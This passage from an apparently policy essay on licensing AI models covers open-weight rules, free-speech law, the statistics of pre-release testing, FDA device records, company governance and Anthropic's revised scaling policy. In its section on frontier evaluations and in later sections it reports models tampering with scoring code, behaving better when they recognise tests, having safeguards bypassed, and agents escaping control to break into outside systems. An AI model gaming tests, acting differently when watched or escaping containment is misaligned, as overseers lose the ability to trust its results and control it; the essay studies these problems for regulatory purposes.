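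The White House seems to have avoided this dispute. Dahlkamp and colleagues cite three unnamed people familiar with its voluntary vetting plan, who said in August that it would focus on the top American models and exempt open-weight ones. The plan already applies only above a capability threshold, so it didn't need an exemption to leave out less capable open models. The exemption matters only for an open model capable enough to cross that threshold, and nobody can reverse the release of such a model.

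Some American companies already build products on foreign open models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese firm Alibaba. By July 2026, according to Techdirt, there was talk of banning Chinese models in the United States. A narrower policy would keep them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and support American open models as an alternative. Either policy would reduce dependence on China, but neither would stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese model.

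A national rule can still be useful. If open models are six months behind the best American ones, blocking a dangerous American model gives software makers up to six months to fix the vulnerabilities it could exploit. A government can also control which AI systems banks, hospitals and cloud companies use in its territory, and it can require developers to prevent accidents in their laboratories even if similar models exist elsewhere. Leakage is a much smaller problem for the CV tool, because the EU's rules also cover a foreign provider if an employer uses the tool's scores in the EU.

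Entry conditions do not keep an AI ability out of the world for long. A rule that delays a company by three months to give the public six months to prepare may be worthwhile if hospitals and software makers use that time, but otherwise it only postpones an attack.

A release rule also does not cover companies' internal use of their models before release, and could prolong it. Toner, quoted by the advocacy group Encode, said that extra barriers to release would lengthen the period in which only the companies have their best models. Outside researchers would also have to wait longer to study those models.

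### India's permission rule

India's government briefly required permission for some models in 2024. In late February, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Gemini answered that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister for information technology, said the answer broke Indian law. On 1 March, a few weeks before a general election, the ministry told online platforms in an advisory to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested, and to label its output as possibly wrong. The platforms had 15 days to report what they had done.

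The advisory gave no tests, no standard and no deadline for the government's answer. It also did not define an unreliable model, and every large language model sometimes makes things up. Founders and investors protested that start-ups could not work under such a rule. On 4 March Chandrasekhar replied that the advisory was meant for large platforms, not start-ups, though the text contained no such exemption. Lawyers doubted that an advisory could bind anyone. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that kept the labels but no longer required permission.

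Opponents can fairly use this story to show how easily officials can announce a vague permission rule with little preparation. It is weaker evidence against a statute with published criteria, which would have avoided most of these faults. The ministry acted in response to a chatbot's unflattering statement about the head of the government, which is more worrying because officials with the power to refuse unreliable models could also use it to refuse models for their politics.

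### Whether a licence restrains speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict expression. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that forbid expression before it happens. Opponents of licensing argue that publishing a model is expression, so a company that needs permission to publish one is in the same position as a newspaper that needs permission to print.

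Opponents' favourite precedent is from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the State Department refused permission for both the program and the paper describing it. A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). The ruling has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it.

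Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the argument fails for a model's parameters, or weights. People write and read source code, but weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot understand without running the model or analysing it by computer. They mainly serve to instruct a machine. Rozenshtein borrows the example of a padlock from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing somebody a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make padlocks speech.

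Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view, arguing that weights are data representing an enormous collection of human speech selected by the developer. The Supreme Court has recognised that selecting and arranging other people's speech is itself expression, even when algorithms do much of it. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would describe the world very differently from one trained on MSNBC. In Paradis's view, it doesn't matter that nobody can read the raw weights, since nobody can read the raw data of a digital photograph either.

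A licensing law that restricts speech because of its content faces strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny and must be substantially related to an important interest, a test that governments often meet. Paradis accepts that some security laws could survive even strict scrutiny, and that the government could more easily regulate dangerous uses.

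Mark and Scher expect that a well-drafted approval law would survive a court challenge. They would have officials test whether a model can, for example, escape control or help build a weapon, without judging its opinions. They also cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government ban legal training for designated terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent. But they acknowledge that a test for weapons instructions examines text, so a court might treat it as a rule about content. They also acknowledge that training a model to avoid one kind of answer can unintentionally change its other answers.

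If a court treated the licence as a restraint on speech, it would require four safeguards that Mark and Scher list: clear standards, a prompt decision, judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. If the White House plan became compulsory, its classified thresholds would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for clear standards. Drug-style approval is hard to reconcile with the government's burden, because it keeps a product off the market when the evidence is merely insufficient. An American law could apply that rule to models only if the courts decided that the law was content-neutral or that models are not speech.

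Recent cases have not settled this. A 2018 New Jersey law makes it a crime to give computer code for printing guns to anyone except a licensed gun manufacturer, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). The group Defense Distributed challenged the law and lost in a federal appeals court in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that code can be protected speech, but found that the group had not shown that its own code was expressive. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something must meet any further test to be protected as speech. A model developer would face the same question and, on Rozenshtein's view of weights, would struggle to answer it.

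Courts may find the text that a model produces easier to protect. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) argues that much of it is speech, though the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to decide, and the parties then settled. Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, calls these the most important legal questions in AI and wants lawyers to look for test cases. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the plaintiffs challenging the June order make a related argument that Fable counts as "informational material", which Congress has exempted from some of the president's emergency powers.

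Even Rozenshtein thinks that users have rights of their own. The machine code on a video game disc is not speech, but the government still may not ban the game's sale, because people have a right to play it. By the same reasoning, an order that cuts every customer off from a chatbot could be easier to challenge than a ban on publishing its weights, since most people use chatbots through a company's servers without needing the weights.

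## Whether tests before release can show that a system is safe

A licensing law would be easier to defend in an American court if its tests reliably separated dangerous models from safe ones. More basically, a regulator who cannot tell the two apart will delay good products and admit bad ones. How much a test can prove depends partly on simple statistics.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester puts a system through n independent trials and it never fails. If the true chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, the tester sets this chance to 5 per cent:

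(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Showing that a system's failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. If an expert needs five minutes to judge each answer, 3,000 trials take 250 hours, or about six weeks, and 3 million take 250,000 hours, or 125 years of full-time work. A program can grade answers much faster, but then somebody has to check the grading. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support the claim of one in a thousand.

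Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. At that rate, Heron would fail about 100 times a day if it handled 100 million conversations daily. How much this matters depends on whether the failures are minor, such as clumsy poems, or dangerous, such as usable recipes for nerve gas.

At 95 per cent confidence, a system with a failure rate of 3/n would still pass one test in twenty by luck, and a company that keeps retraining and retesting gets more chances to pass this way. If it tests 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of one in a thousand, the chance that at least one completes 3,000 trials without a failure is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. A regulator therefore needs to see the results for all 20 versions.

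### How far a self-driving car must drive

In 2016 *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which is close to the figure for Tutt's proposed standard. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

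That figure is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, the company would have to record about 96 deaths. The table gives the miles needed for three kinds of claim. The figure in the last row is also large enough to give the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement.

| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
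|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, after a test with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The measured rate is within 20 per cent of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 per cent better than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The fleet of 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles, but only a month to drive 1.6 million. Testing before release can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about common accidents but very little about rare ones. The problem gets worse as the cars improve, because safer cars have fewer accidents to count.

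Kalra and Paddock recommended simulations, pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence arrives. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, has since driven well over 100 million miles without a human at the wheel, many with paying passengers. It accumulated those miles by opening in one city after another, so its record supports staged release more than a single test before release.

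### Attackers and changing use

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent of one another. These assumptions roughly hold for a car on ordinary roads, but not for a chatbot under attack, because attackers search for its weak points.

If one request in ten million gets past Heron's safeguards because of some odd wording, a test with 3 million random requests would miss that wording about three times in four. An attacker can do much better than chance by adjusting each failed request and keeping the changes that bring the answer closer. Once the attacker publishes a version that works, anyone can copy it, and the failure rate that the testers measured doesn't predict how often those people will get past the safeguards.

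Trials can also be less independent than they look. If a tester writes 30 questions and rephrases each one 100 times, the 3,000 answers may provide little more information than 30 would. Using only one wording of each question is no better. Levy and Perl, two researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, cite an experiment in which small changes to the form of a request, but not its meaning, made leading language models switch between refusing and complying in 5 to 20 per cent of cases.

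The way people use a model also changes. Carpenter and Ezell warned that once customers have retrained it or connected it to new tools, the trials run before release no longer resemble real use.

### A certificate for a stated failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose to certify a narrower claim. A public authority decides how often a system may fail, and over what range of inputs. The developer then tests the system on inputs sampled from that range and calculates an upper limit on its true failure rate. The system passes if this limit is no higher than the rate the authority chose. The tester doesn't need to see inside the system, but must repeat the test after any material update or change of use.

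To test a car's automatic braking system, the tester would start with a photograph of a pedestrian and make many copies with added glare, scratches or noise. For each copy, the tester records the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester can estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the sample. The tester repeats this with many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. Researchers could calculate the exact answer for a small network designed to prevent aircraft collisions, and the method's estimates were within 1 per cent of it.

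When the permitted failure rate is very low, the margin must be very small, and a small margin requires many photographs. Under Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl use, a margin of t at 99 per cent confidence requires about 2.3/t² photographs. That is 23,000 for a margin of one in a hundred and 2.3 million for one in a thousand. Their hypothetical braking example borrows aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. A margin of one in a billion would require 2.3 × 10^18 photographs, which nobody could collect.

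Language models are harder to certify. When researchers added random typing errors to text, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer held, although the estimates stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the true values. The certificate also does not cover deliberate attacks, inputs outside the agreed range, or fairness. In Heron's view, these omissions include most of what worries supporters of approval.

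The method is more promising for ordinary products. For instance, an authority could require that changing only the layout of a CV moves a candidate into or out of the Ghent tool's top five in no more than one case in a hundred. The AI Act currently sets no such limit. But the tool could meet this requirement and still mark women down, and certification cannot correct a badly chosen requirement. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software followed its specification, but the specification allowed it to push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor.

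### The record of AI medical devices

The FDA has been clearing AI products before sale for decades. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) puts the total by September 2026 at more than 1,600, most of them in radiology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), none of the products the agency had authorised by June appeared to use generative AI. The FDA's experience is therefore with fairly narrow programs, which ought to be easier to test than a chatbot.

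*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. Of these, 877 had reached the market through the 510(k) route, which relies on comparison with an older device, 22 through the De Novo route and only two through premarket approval. According to the public summaries, 505 devices (56 per cent) had a clinical performance study and 218 did not. The summaries for the other 180 did not mention whether there had been one. Only 12 of the studies were randomised trials.

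Studies of whether patients do better are even rarer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the devices cleared by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial, and found three that researchers had tested on outcomes such as death, illness or return to hospital. A program may find tumours very accurately without helping patients, because doctors ignore it or the extra tumours it finds are harmless.

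The best evidence that testing before sale matters comes from recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3 per cent) in 182 separate events. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of these events. About 43 per cent of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for type of manufacturer, year of clearance and medical specialty.

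Something other than missing studies may explain the recalls. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, which Lee and colleagues suggest may reflect investor pressure to launch early. Large companies also sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, re-examined the 903 devices and at first found a similar gap. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8 per cent of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. But they had also recalled 12.1 per cent of the devices that combine software with equipment, against 2.1 per cent of software-only devices, and equipment can break for reasons unrelated to AI. After allowing for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated a typical device's risk of recall in the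 first year at 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely. The link between clinical testing and fewer recalls is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

The most common problem among the recalled devices was in how people used them. A test in the maker's laboratory would probably miss many such problems. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because they leave out devices whose mistakes go unnoticed.

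A simple comparison of recall rates cannot show whether premarket approval, the stricter route, makes devices safer, because the FDA assigns devices to routes by risk. Of the 43 recalled devices in Windecker and colleagues' data, 42 had used the 510(k) route, but so had 97 per cent of all the devices. For medical devices of every kind, Dubin and colleagues (2021), writing in *JAMA Network Open*, found that those with premarket approval were nearly three times as likely to be recalled as those cleared under 510(k). This doesn't mean that strict review makes devices worse, since the riskiest devices would probably have more recalls under any system.

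The FDA has nevertheless kept its check before sale. Harrison.ai, an Australian company, asked it to exempt some radiology software if the maker already had a similar device on the market and promised monitoring, openness and training for users. *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026) reports that the agency refused in September 2026, finding that neither the company nor the public comments had shown the check to be unnecessary. The agency is still working out what to check in generative AI devices, and in August it asked the public how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

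### Clearing updates in advance

The FDA normally reviews one fixed version of a device, and a significant change can require a new submission. That suits a pacemaker better than a program whose maker wants to retrain it every few months. Since 2022, federal law has let the maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

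A company might, for example, sell a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans, and expect hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan could say that it will retrain the program on images from each new scanner, test it on 1,000 scans that its engineers have never seen, and release the update only if the program still finds at least 95 per cent of bleeds. If the company wanted the program to find skull fractures too, it would need to go back to the agency, because that is a new use. The company would also have to replace the test scans from time to time, because its engineers would otherwise learn from repeated results how to do well on those particular images.

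Few makers use the procedure so far. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 used it.

A regulator of frontier models could use the same idea for routine updates, such as adding a language or shortening answers. It would work less well for a larger training run. The maker of the brain-scan program knows what the update should change and which test would reveal a fault, but the developer of a much more capable model may not know what the model can do until after training.

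### What evaluations of frontier models catch and miss

Evaluations can find dangers. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because, after testing, it could no longer rule out that the model could seriously help people trying to make biological weapons. METR, a non-profit that tests models, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in between 1 and 2 per cent of its attempts at tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that measured its performance. The developers knew of these problems when they released the models.

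Outside testers often have little time, however. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. A person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Limited access is also a problem, because a tester who can use only the public version of a model, with its filters running, can't tell whether the model lacks an ability or a filter is blocking it.

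Models can also recognise tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, and people scored 0.92. This is a problem because models don't always behave the same way in tests as in real use.

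In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, reported that they had trained o3 not to secretly break rules, which reduced the rate at which it did so in their tests from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also said more often that it was probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this belief made it behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some cases.

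Both problems affected the testing of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received its first version of the model on 24 January 2026, less than two weeks before release. It declined to give a formal judgement because the model so often mentioned being in a test, and Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without many more experiments. An approval regime would have to decide what to do when a tester gives no judgement. Under the drug rule, where missing evidence counts against the applicant, the release of Opus 4.6 would have had to wait. Models can also mistake real situations for tests, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it took a real company's systems for part of a simulation.

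Tests of safeguards become outdated most quickly. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though this was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations by disguising the purpose of its requests. Fable 5 was tested at length before launch, but Amazon's researchers got around some of its safeguards within days.

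### The claims that a test can support

A test before release can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, because one clear demonstration is enough. Proving that the model lacks the ability is much harder, because testers may miss it if they have too little time or poor tools, or if the model performs below its full ability during the test. A regulator can therefore be more confident in refusing a model that fails than in approving one that passes.

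| Claim | How well a test before release can support it |
|---|---|
| Heron can find and exploit flaws in banking software | Well, if it does so once under controlled conditions |
| A scan reader misses fewer than one bleed in a hundred at hospitals like those in the test | Well, with a few hundred or a few thousand representative scans |
| Heron cannot help a novice make a pathogen | Moderately, if skilled testers had the unfiltered model and enough time |
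| Heron's safeguards withstand a named team for a stated number of hours | Well for that team, but only until someone finds a better method |
| Nobody will ever get past Heron's safeguards | Not at all |
| Heron will behave well when it thinks nobody is watching | Poorly, as long as it can recognise tests |
| Heron has less than a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe | Not by counting failures, since one catastrophe would be too many |

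These limits are a reason for approvals to state their conditions and expire. Lee and colleagues suggest something like this for medical devices, with clearances that lapse unless the maker later supplies confirming data. An approval for Heron might state that ten experienced attackers with full access spent 600 hours on its biological safeguards and found no general way past them. It could last six months, or end sooner if somebody found one.

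## Whether a firm's governance predicts safe products

If Heron's approval is meant to end as soon as somebody gets past its safeguards, that condition works only if the developer notices and reports the breach. The regulator still has to trust the company to some extent, however good the tests are. People who want regulators to assess the developer also expect a well-run company to make safer models. Regulators of medical software and vehicles have already acted on similar expectations.

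### The FDA's precertification pilot

In July 2017 the FDA began to explore whether it could judge makers of medical software largely by their organisation, because its device rules suited hardware better than programs that change every few weeks. Under the plan, the agency would carry out an "excellence appraisal" of each company. A company that passed could sell some programs after a shorter review, or without one, and would keep sending the agency data on how those programs performed.

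More than 100 companies applied, according to Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine. The agency chose nine, which RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, lists as Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It stopped at nine because a federal paperwork law requires White House approval before an agency asks ten or more companies the same questions.

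Officials made two-day visits to the companies and, over several years, spoke to their engineers, security specialists, clinical staff and customer service teams. They looked at twelve areas, including leadership, risk management, control of changes and outsourced work. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the final report on the pilot, describes 250 performance measures in nine categories:

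- complaints
- data quality
- defects
- device activations and users' adherence
- regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work
- releases
- rollbacks, in which a company withdraws a faulty update
- services
- security

Officials learned more from these figures than from the written procedures. A company might have an excellent complaints procedure and still leave half of its complaints unanswered for a month.

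The agency then tried using the appraisals in its reviews. Staff took applications they had already decided and replaced some of the usual software documents with an appraisal summary. They concluded that a reviewer needed either a bare statement that the company had passed or a full report to study alongside the device, because anything in between raised more questions than it answered.

The agency also planned to compare its normal decisions on new devices with decisions based on mock applications built around an appraisal. It limited this test to the De Novo route, and nine companies produced few devices that qualified. Special controls written for an appraised company's device under that route would also have applied to similar devices from unappraised companies. The agency couldn't require participants to supply more information than the law already required, and the information they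 volunteered was hard to compare. In September 2022 it concluded that the scheme was not practical under existing law and that Congress would have to create new powers.

Some of the difficulties were not legal. The agency deliberately began the early appraisals without fixed criteria, and the results were too vague to support decisions. It also found that an appraisal could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews for all moderate-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, it needed to do more work before it could say which ones could go on sale based on an appraisal alone. Steve Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the agency, still thinks the idea deserves another try with more support from Congress (Silverman, in *Digital Health Precertification*).

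The pilot did not test whether well-governed companies make safer software. The agency assumed that rigorous processes lead to safe products, and it studied nine volunteer companies with no comparison group. It learned that officials can measure how a software company works, but it published no evidence that companies with better results made software with fewer dangerous faults.

### Certifying the carmaker before the car

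UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires a review of the manufacturer in addition to a review of the vehicle. An approval authority first audits the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, which covers how it finds and handles risks from design until the cars are on the road. If the system passes, the manufacturer receives a certificate that lasts up to three years. It can then apply for type approval of a particular vehicle, and must show that it has protected that vehicle against attack. itemis' *UNECE R155* explains that the manufacturer must pass each review separately. A certified manufacturer would still fail the vehicle review if a hacker could reach the car's brakes through its music system.

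The rule has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024, and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car-security firm VicOne. It can keep products off the market. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car's electronics predated the rule and would have cost too much to upgrade. This is good evidence that authorities enforce the rule, but it doesn't show that thieves and hackers now succeed less often.

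The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* notes that manufacturers must also show that they manage the risks from their suppliers. A similar duty would be useful for AI, since Anthropic's models reached outside systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

Germany reported that assessment and enforcement were harder in a case where one authority had certified the management system and another had approved the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend UN R155 and UN R156* (2026) describes a plan to require the same authority to do both reviews. American legislators could create the same problem if they had one agency license developers and another approve models.

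Under the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, the approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, assesses its safety concept, checks whether its simulations are credible and has the vehicle tested. The manufacturer must also report on safety after sale. The UN's rules for automated driving likewise combine an audit of the safety management system with a safety case.

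In these regimes, the audit mainly helps officials decide how far to believe the evidence about the product, so it is useful even if a firm's governance predicts nothing by itself. Suppose a robotaxi company claims in its safety case that its cars stop for a person lying in the road, and cites 100,000 simulated encounters. An auditor then finds that any engineer can alter the simulator without review. Officials now have reason to doubt the result, even if every simulated car stopped.

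### Repute, finances and competence

Britain also examines the company's character. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle first goes through type approval, and then the government decides whether to authorise it as self-driving. The authorisation names the organisation responsible for the system, according to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024). That organisation must be of good repute, have good financial standing and be capable of carrying out its duties competently. A company that runs vehicles with no human in charge must pass the same three tests to get an operator's licence.

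The financial test matters because software needs maintenance, and a company that runs out of money can't keep fixing its products, however good its procedures were. Pear Therapeutics, one of the nine companies in the FDA's pilot, filed for bankruptcy seven months after the pilot ended. The test of repute is harder to apply fairly, because an official could use it to exclude a company for criticising the minister as well as for lying about a crash.

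The Act also makes it an offence to give officials false or misleading safety information or to withhold information they require. Its standard for the vehicles is that they should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. These provisions have no track record yet. In January 2026 the government was still taking evidence on the detailed approval and authorisation rules, according to Gardner (2026), a lawyer at Shoosmiths.

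### Cruise

In 2023, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless cars, lost its permits in California because it had not been candid. On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

State officials said Cruise had not at first given them the complete video, which included the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shared the footage promptly. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for deployment, though Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The department's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds, including that the manufacturer had misrepresented safety information. The others concern the danger of the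 vehicles and the way Cruise was testing them.

The department relied on several grounds, so nobody can say whether it would have suspended the permits for the misrepresentation alone. Candour still mattered, because a regulator that sees a few minutes of video depends on the company for everything else, and one serious omission casts doubt on all the company's other reports. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

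The case supports honesty as a condition for keeping a permit more than as a test for granting one, because officials learned how Cruise handled bad news only after the crash. Less than two months earlier, another state agency had allowed the company to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

California has since made a similar accusation against an AI developer. In November 2026 its attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control over its experiments while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. The court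 has not ruled on these claims. If the claims are true, they are the kind of evidence a licensing official would most want, but they would have come too late to prevent the attack.

### What an assessor of AI developers can examine

An assessor can start with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. It requires a company to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. Outside auditors can certify compliance. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may fail or how dangerous it may be. Anthropic was certified in January 2025, a year before the earliest of its four known break-ins. These accidents show that certification doesn't guarantee safety, though one company's accidents can't show that the standard is useless. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes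 the company's approach as "informed by" the standard, which is a weaker claim than certification.

Assessors can learn more about dangerous models from safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The paper also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to apply "appropriate safeguards", for example, but easy to check whether it delayed release until two outside teams had tested the model.

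Incident records come closest to measuring harm, but they make companies look safer if they don't look for incidents or don't disclose them. California's lawsuit claims that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). If the claim is true, a hypothetical competitor that disclosed all 40 of its incidents would look worse on the public record despite having at most half as many. An assessor therefore needs the company's internal logs, and has to know how many tests the company ran and how carefully it searched the logs.

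### Whether developers keep their commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked 16 companies against commitments they had made in 2023 and 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. On protecting model parameters from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

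These scores measure disclosure, so a company could protect its models well and still score zero because it kept its security arrangements secret, which may be prudent. A high score is also weak evidence of safety. OpenAI ranked first, but its models broke into Hugging Face 18 months after the study's cut-off date.

The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, ranks Anthropic first overall and gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic then disclosed four break-ins by its own models. It found the first three by searching its test runs, so the disclosures may partly reflect the good governance that earned it the top ranking. Nobody knows what an equally thorough search would find at the three companies with failing grades.

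An outside review of a company's internal records would provide better evidence. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for such reviews because outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its own framework. Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, had already promised to commission them. A review can show that a company followed its framework, but the framework may still be too weak to prevent harm.

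### Anthropic's pause commitment

A company can also change its promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out stricter safeguards for more capable models. In the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, the company committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic removed that commitment in Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026.

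Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most quick tests, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models arrived before such studies finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, no company could alone meet the strictest requirements, such as security against the most capable foreign intelligence services.

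Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic publishes safety goals and grades its own progress on them, but calls the goals "nonbinding". It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. One critic argued in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the earlier text read as an unconditional promise, with no exception for what competitors did. Anthropic says in its defence that it always meant to revise the policy, and it did explain the change openly. But an official who had licensed the company in January because of the pause commitment would have lost the reason for the licence within weeks. The changelog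 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July. A licence based on a company's framework would need to bar the company from weakening the framework without the regulator's consent.

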